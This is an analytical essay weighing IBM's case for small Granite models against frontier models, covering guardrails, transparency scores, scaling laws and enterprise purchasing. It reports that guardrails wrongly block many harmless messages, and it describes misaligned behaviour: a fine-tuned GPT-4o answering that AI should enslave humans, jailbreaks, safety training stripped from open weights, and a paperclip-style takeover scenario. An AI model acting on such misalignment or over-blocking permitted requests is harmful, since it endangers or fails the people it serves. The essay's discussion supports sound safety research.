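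Outside tests are fairly favourable too. *GuardBench*, by Bassani and Sanchez, assembled 40 datasets for comparing guardrail models, and Guardian models took six of the top ten places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models and found that all did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, though a version of Guardian held up best. Companies should therefore expect less from any guardrail than its benchmark score suggests.

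Guardian also lets users write their own criteria, which is the feature closest to what Puri describes. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* advises testing these criteria before relying on them, and lists English as the only supported language. IBM's published scores don't measure how well a company's own criteria will work.

Guardrails also block harmless messages. Artificial Analysis, which compares guardrails in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that some catch more harmful content but also block more harmless content. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages a day, 500 of them harmful. A guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 450 harmful messages and 1,990 harmless ones. About 82% of the blocked messages would be harmless, even though the guardrail classified about 98% of all messages correctly.

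None of this requires Granite as the main model. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* says Guardian can check prompts and responses from any AI model, so a company could use it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Disclosure and certification

IBM has a much better record on disclosure than its competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average was 41, and the AI company Writer came second with 72.

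The index consists of 100 items, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. 34 items cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use. IBM and six other companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for another six. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

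IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model. It was the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data and the only one to release code for training and running its model. It reported that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost $10 million in total. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information that outsiders could not find. Some of IBM's lead may therefore reflect the effort it put into its report, though that effort made more information public.

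The index measures disclosure, not model quality. For example, IBM earned a point for including safety scores of 0.81 to 0.87 for an earlier Granite model in its report, but much worse scores would have earned the same point. The researchers assessed Granite 3.3, so the result doesn't cover the Granite 4 models.

No company, including IBM, adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to evaluate its models. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, so this lack of disclosure weakens IBM's benchmark results as well as other companies'. Puri complained to Krietzberg that some benchmarks had leaked.

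The results also show that releasing a model's weights is different from being open about its training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Meta at 31, DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, although all three released the weights of the models assessed. Writer scored 72 without releasing its model's weights. In his conversation with Krietzberg, Puri had cited DeepSeek-R1 as a victory for open technology. DeepSeek's score of 32 was for that model, which is also far too large to count as small.

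IBM's other main credential is ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. IBM says the certification followed an extensive external audit of its training, testing and data governance. The certificate covers the management system behind Granite, so it is evidence that IBM has procedures for finding and handling problems, but it doesn't show how often Granite gives a false or harmful answer. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the same certification, so a company can also get this assurance from a frontier supplier.

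IBM's bug bounty programme tests the model's behaviour more directly, offering outside researchers up to $100,000 in payouts for successful jailbreaks in business-like settings. Customers would learn more about safety from the number of successful attacks, and how quickly IBM fixed the flaws they exposed, than from the certificate.

### How fine-tuning can weaken safety

Fine-tuning is central to the case for small models, but it can undo some of the maker's safety work. IBM has about 80 policies on how Granite should handle sensitive subjects, and IBM Research says its staff generate example questions and answers to teach the model each one. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless, so a customer who fine-tunes Granite may weaken what IBM taught it.

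In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the effect disappeared.

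GPT-4o is not a small model, so small size does not explain the result. Few companies would train on data this bad, but a company may not notice bad examples in a large set of old records. A company that tunes a model should repeat its safety tests afterwards, including tests on subjects unrelated to the new data. It can also keep a separate guardrail model, which doesn't change when the main model is tuned, or use retrieval, which changes no parameters.

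Tests have found many small models easy to jailbreak, but the results vary widely between developers, so a company should check the results for the particular model it plans to use.

### Puri on wider risks

Puri takes everyday risks such as bias and false answers seriously, and thinks companies can already manage them with monitoring and guardrails. He admits that this still means combining several systems. He is much less confident about autonomous agents that work with other agents, which raise new questions of security and oversight. He told Foreign Press USA that "we are not there yet at all" on governing them.

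His general remedy is openness. He told Krietzberg that developers can't make technology safe by hiding it and asking people to trust them, but added that openness is "necessary but not sufficient". His colleague Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, made a similar argument after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Thomas (2026) argues in *Open Source, After Mythos* that security improves more often through scrutiny than concealment.

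The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read the source code, find a faulty line and fix it for everyone. Reading a model's billions of parameters doesn't reveal its faults in the same way, although outsiders can learn a lot by running and testing the model. Open weights also let anyone remove a model's safety training, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This matters more for a model that can break into computer systems than for one that sorts invoices.

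Krietzberg also asked about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. He mentioned the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone because they might stop it. Puri replied that "definitely we are not in the camp of existential risk". He argued that such a risk would require consciousness, and that today's models still only predict the next token.

Neither reason is strong. The AI in the thought experiment needs a goal, the means to pursue it and nobody able to stop it, but it doesn't need to feel anything. A model produces its output by predicting tokens, and this doesn't obviously limit what it can do. Earlier in the conversation, Puri described agents built on such models that plan, use tools and revise their plans when something goes wrong.

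Puri also said in February 2025 that AI was nowhere near posing an existential risk. That claim is easier to defend, but models have become far more capable since then. A better argument for his position would be that a small model with a narrow job and few tools can do little damage even if it misbehaves. That protection weakens as companies give their models more tools and freedom to act.

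## What does the argument imply about scaling and the frontier laboratories?

Puri disputes that most companies need the largest AI model. He does not dispute that larger models keep improving or that building the largest one pays, so his case is not a prediction that the race to build them will fail, though it is easily read as one. He grants that research on general models improves the small ones too. Some of his colleagues at IBM go further, most clearly its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who doubts that the laboratories will earn back what they spend.

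### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a language model improves as its developer makes it larger or trains it on more text. They measure improvement by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as size, data and computing power grow. They advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into size. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that size and data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted this formula:

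L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Because the formula adds the two penalties, a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. Hoffmann's group trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A model with 8 billion parameters would reach the same loss after about 26 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the smaller model would need about twice as many to train. But running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token,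 so the smaller model would need only about a ninth as many for each token it processes.

The savings from using the smaller model would offset its extra training after about 5.3 trillion tokens. A call centre that processes a million messages of 1,000 tokens a month would need more than 400 years to reach that total. A developer with thousands of customers could reach it quickly, and a company that downloads an open-weight model gets the savings without paying for the training. This is the best theoretical argument for small models, and it comes from research that also encouraged the laboratories to build large ones.

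But the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters can't fall below 1.86 however much text the developer adds, because the size penalty alone is 0.17. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would reach 1.80. These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann's group trained, and the constants describe the training methods of 2022. Better methods give a lower loss for the same size and data.

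### Better training methods

Kaplan and McCandlish co-founded Anthropic, where Kaplan is now chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss of Anthropic's models since 2023 and attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

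Models under the threshold can still be large. One with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is just below it. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes all stages of training, and a commenter there points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed it.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The difference was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar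 losses but scored 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

Test conditions varied between models, so small differences in score mean little, but a gap of 22 points is harder to dismiss. The gap favors Puri's argument, because developers can also apply reinforcement learning to small models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in frontier capabilities to April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

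But pretraining is still producing gains. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analyses data on 13 OpenAI models. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the same data.

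The cause of the recent pace is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This fits the observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. If gw is right, the recent pace may not last. According to Radar Digital, capability scores have not sped up to match. Still, the evidence is now against any case for small models that relies on pretraining having stalled.

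Puri is right that purpose-built models benefit from general research, but frontier models may benefit more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, so it would probably get only part of the gain.

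### How quickly small models catch up

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that could run on one high-end gaming GPU matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It based the estimate on benchmarks, and cautioned that the lag on real work might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

IBM makes a similar claim. Eye on AI's *Why IBM Is Betting Everything on Small AI Models* (2026), the description of a podcast interview with Sriram Raghavan, vice president of AI at IBM Research, says an 8-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on code and mathematics. IBM had announced such results in mathematics in February 2025, nine months after GPT-4o came out. The method, inference-time scaling, uses more computing power on each question, for example by generating many answers and choosing the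 best. If the small model generates 50 answers, it does as much arithmetic as a 400-billion-parameter model generating one, which removes most of the advantage of being small.

Waiting nine months for a small model to catch up with a frontier model can cost a company a little or a lot. Suppose the frontier model would save $50,000 a month in labour and cost $10,000 a month to run. Waiting would forfeit $360,000. If the small model then cost almost nothing to run, the company would need three years of lower bills to make up the loss. Waiting makes more sense for tasks that small models can nearly do already.

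Small models catch up so fast partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its large R1 model to produce about 800,000 training examples and tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The tuned model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

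Raghavan says IBM trains Granite directly, without distilling it from larger models. His reasons include safety and data lineage, which means being able to trace where training material came from. A bank that has to account for its software may value that. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. But DeepSeek's experiment suggests that IBM may be giving up a lot of performance by not distilling. The distinction also isn't absolute, since IBM's descriptions of earlier Granite versions list synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

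If distillation matters this much, small models would probably improve more slowly if developers stopped building large ones.

### The laboratories' case

OpenAI's chief scientist takes nearly the opposite view from Puri of where useful AI comes from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many specialised methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence a model gains from one general process, learning to predict a very large body of data. On this view, a general model can turn out to be good at tasks it wasn't built for, unlike a model built only to sort invoices.

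No company would have listed research mathematics as a use case, for example, and there was no large market for a narrow model that did it. Lorica reports that general models have recently produced a run of new mathematical results, and that Pachocki thinks a similar burst could come in AI training methods as early as 2027.

AI research may matter more to the laboratories' finances. AP (2026) reported an outside assessment's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily check that assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is right, a frontier model is valuable partly because it helps to build the next one. A laboratory could then have good reason to train a model that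 few of its customers need.

This does not undermine Puri's argument, because an insurer has no use for a model that improves AI training. But the laboratories are investing in the hope of new uses, which his 5–10% estimate does not include.

The frontier laboratories also sell cheaper models, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Google's Flash and OpenAI's mini versions of GPT. A company can therefore follow much of Puri's advice without buying anything from IBM or leaving its current supplier.

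### Do frontier models pay?

Krishna's doubts are about the companies building data centres. In late 2025 he told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that equipping a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion. They had announced about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion, and he reckoned that they would need about $800 billion a year in profit just to cover the interest. He also said that the equipment needs replacing after about five years. Replacing all $8 trillion worth that often would cost another $1.6 trillion a year, though buildings and power lines last longer.

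The arithmetic is sound for the plans as announced, but companies can cancel or delay them if revenue falls short. Better training methods could also let the same data centres earn more. Poor returns for the laboratories would not show that their customers had chosen badly, because if investors are subsidising frontier models, those customers are getting a bargain, at least until prices rise.

IBM has its own reasons to doubt the data centre boom. In July 2026 Krishna admitted that IBM had underestimated how far customers would shift their spending towards AI infrastructure, and its shares fell 25% (IANS, *IBM CEO admits AI infrastructure spending hit harder than expected*, 2026). About a week later he said that a third of the delayed software deals had come back (Colombo, *IBM CEO addresses Wall Street tech panic*, 2026). IBM's AI business brings in more than $4 billion a year in recurring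 revenue, according to Millward (*IBM CEO Krishna*, 2026). That business grows when companies run many models on systems IBM manages.

The laboratories have an equally obvious interest, since they charge by the token and need customers to want the newest model to justify the cost of training it. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders too.

### What companies buy

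Figures on companies' purchases are scarce, and the firms that publish them usually have a financial interest in the results. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of companies' language model use, down from 19% a year earlier. It also estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models. By these estimates, companies were moving away from the models IBM recommends.

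OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and its investor Andreessen Horowitz found much higher use of open-weight models. Their *State of AI* (2025), based on 100 trillion tokens, put these models' share at about a third by late 2025. But more than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play, which is not office work, and models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share.

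Both reports are a year old, and neither measures whether the buyers chose well. A company may buy a frontier model because it needs one, or because nobody there has tested anything cheaper. Still, if small models could do most company work at a fraction of the cost, more companies would probably have switched by the time the reports came out. Puri's case fits the figures better as advice to companies than as a description of what they buy.

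In November 2026 Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, leaning towards three, and leave 20% to large proprietary models, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*. The forecast is bold because 80% is more than double the open-weight share on OpenRouter, where users can already switch models easily.

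An 80% share of tokens for open-weight models would also support Puri's case less than it might seem to. Many of the strongest open-weight models are very large, so small models could lose ground even as the open-weight share grew. With the other 20% of tokens, proprietary models would still take more than half the revenue if their tokens cost over four times as much as open-weight ones, and 71% at ten times the price. Token share doesn't measure the share of tasks either, since agents use so many tokens.

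In his Fortune essay, Krishna argues that companies should make AI cheaper to run instead of rationing it. He objects to firms that cap tokens or keep the most capable models for "an approved few". Like those firms, Puri wants to limit the use of frontier models, but he would do so by task, so a junior clerk with a hard problem would get one and an executive writing an email would not.

Krishna's main remedy depends little on model size. On IBM's own systems, he writes, 98% of the text that agents needed was already in the cache. Together with other improvements, this let the same hardware do seven times as much work, which cuts the cost of each job by 86%. The simplest routing calculation gave about the same saving for switching most work to small models, but Krishna's remedy also works for large open-weight models. He adds that suppliers of frontier models can change their caching discounts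 whenever they like. Fortune notes that IBM sells the kind of software he recommends.

### When the newest models are delayed

Companies that rely on frontier models also depend on the laboratories to release them. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down, but that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

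The delay may affect customers' plans more than the pace of AI. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The company also has stronger models that customers can't buy. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, describes three unreleased models, the latest of which scores well above Fable 5.2.

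A company that already uses Fable 5.2 keeps what it has, but one that has promised its customers a product that only the next model can run is at risk. A company can protect itself against this by building on models it has already tested. If those models have open weights, no supplier can withdraw them.

Longer pauses would have mixed effects on small models. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the laboratories held back releases for that long, open-weight developers could close much of the gap with the frontier models that companies can buy. But developers who distil their models from the newest frontier systems would have to use older ones. This would affect IBM less if it trains Granite as Raghavan describes.
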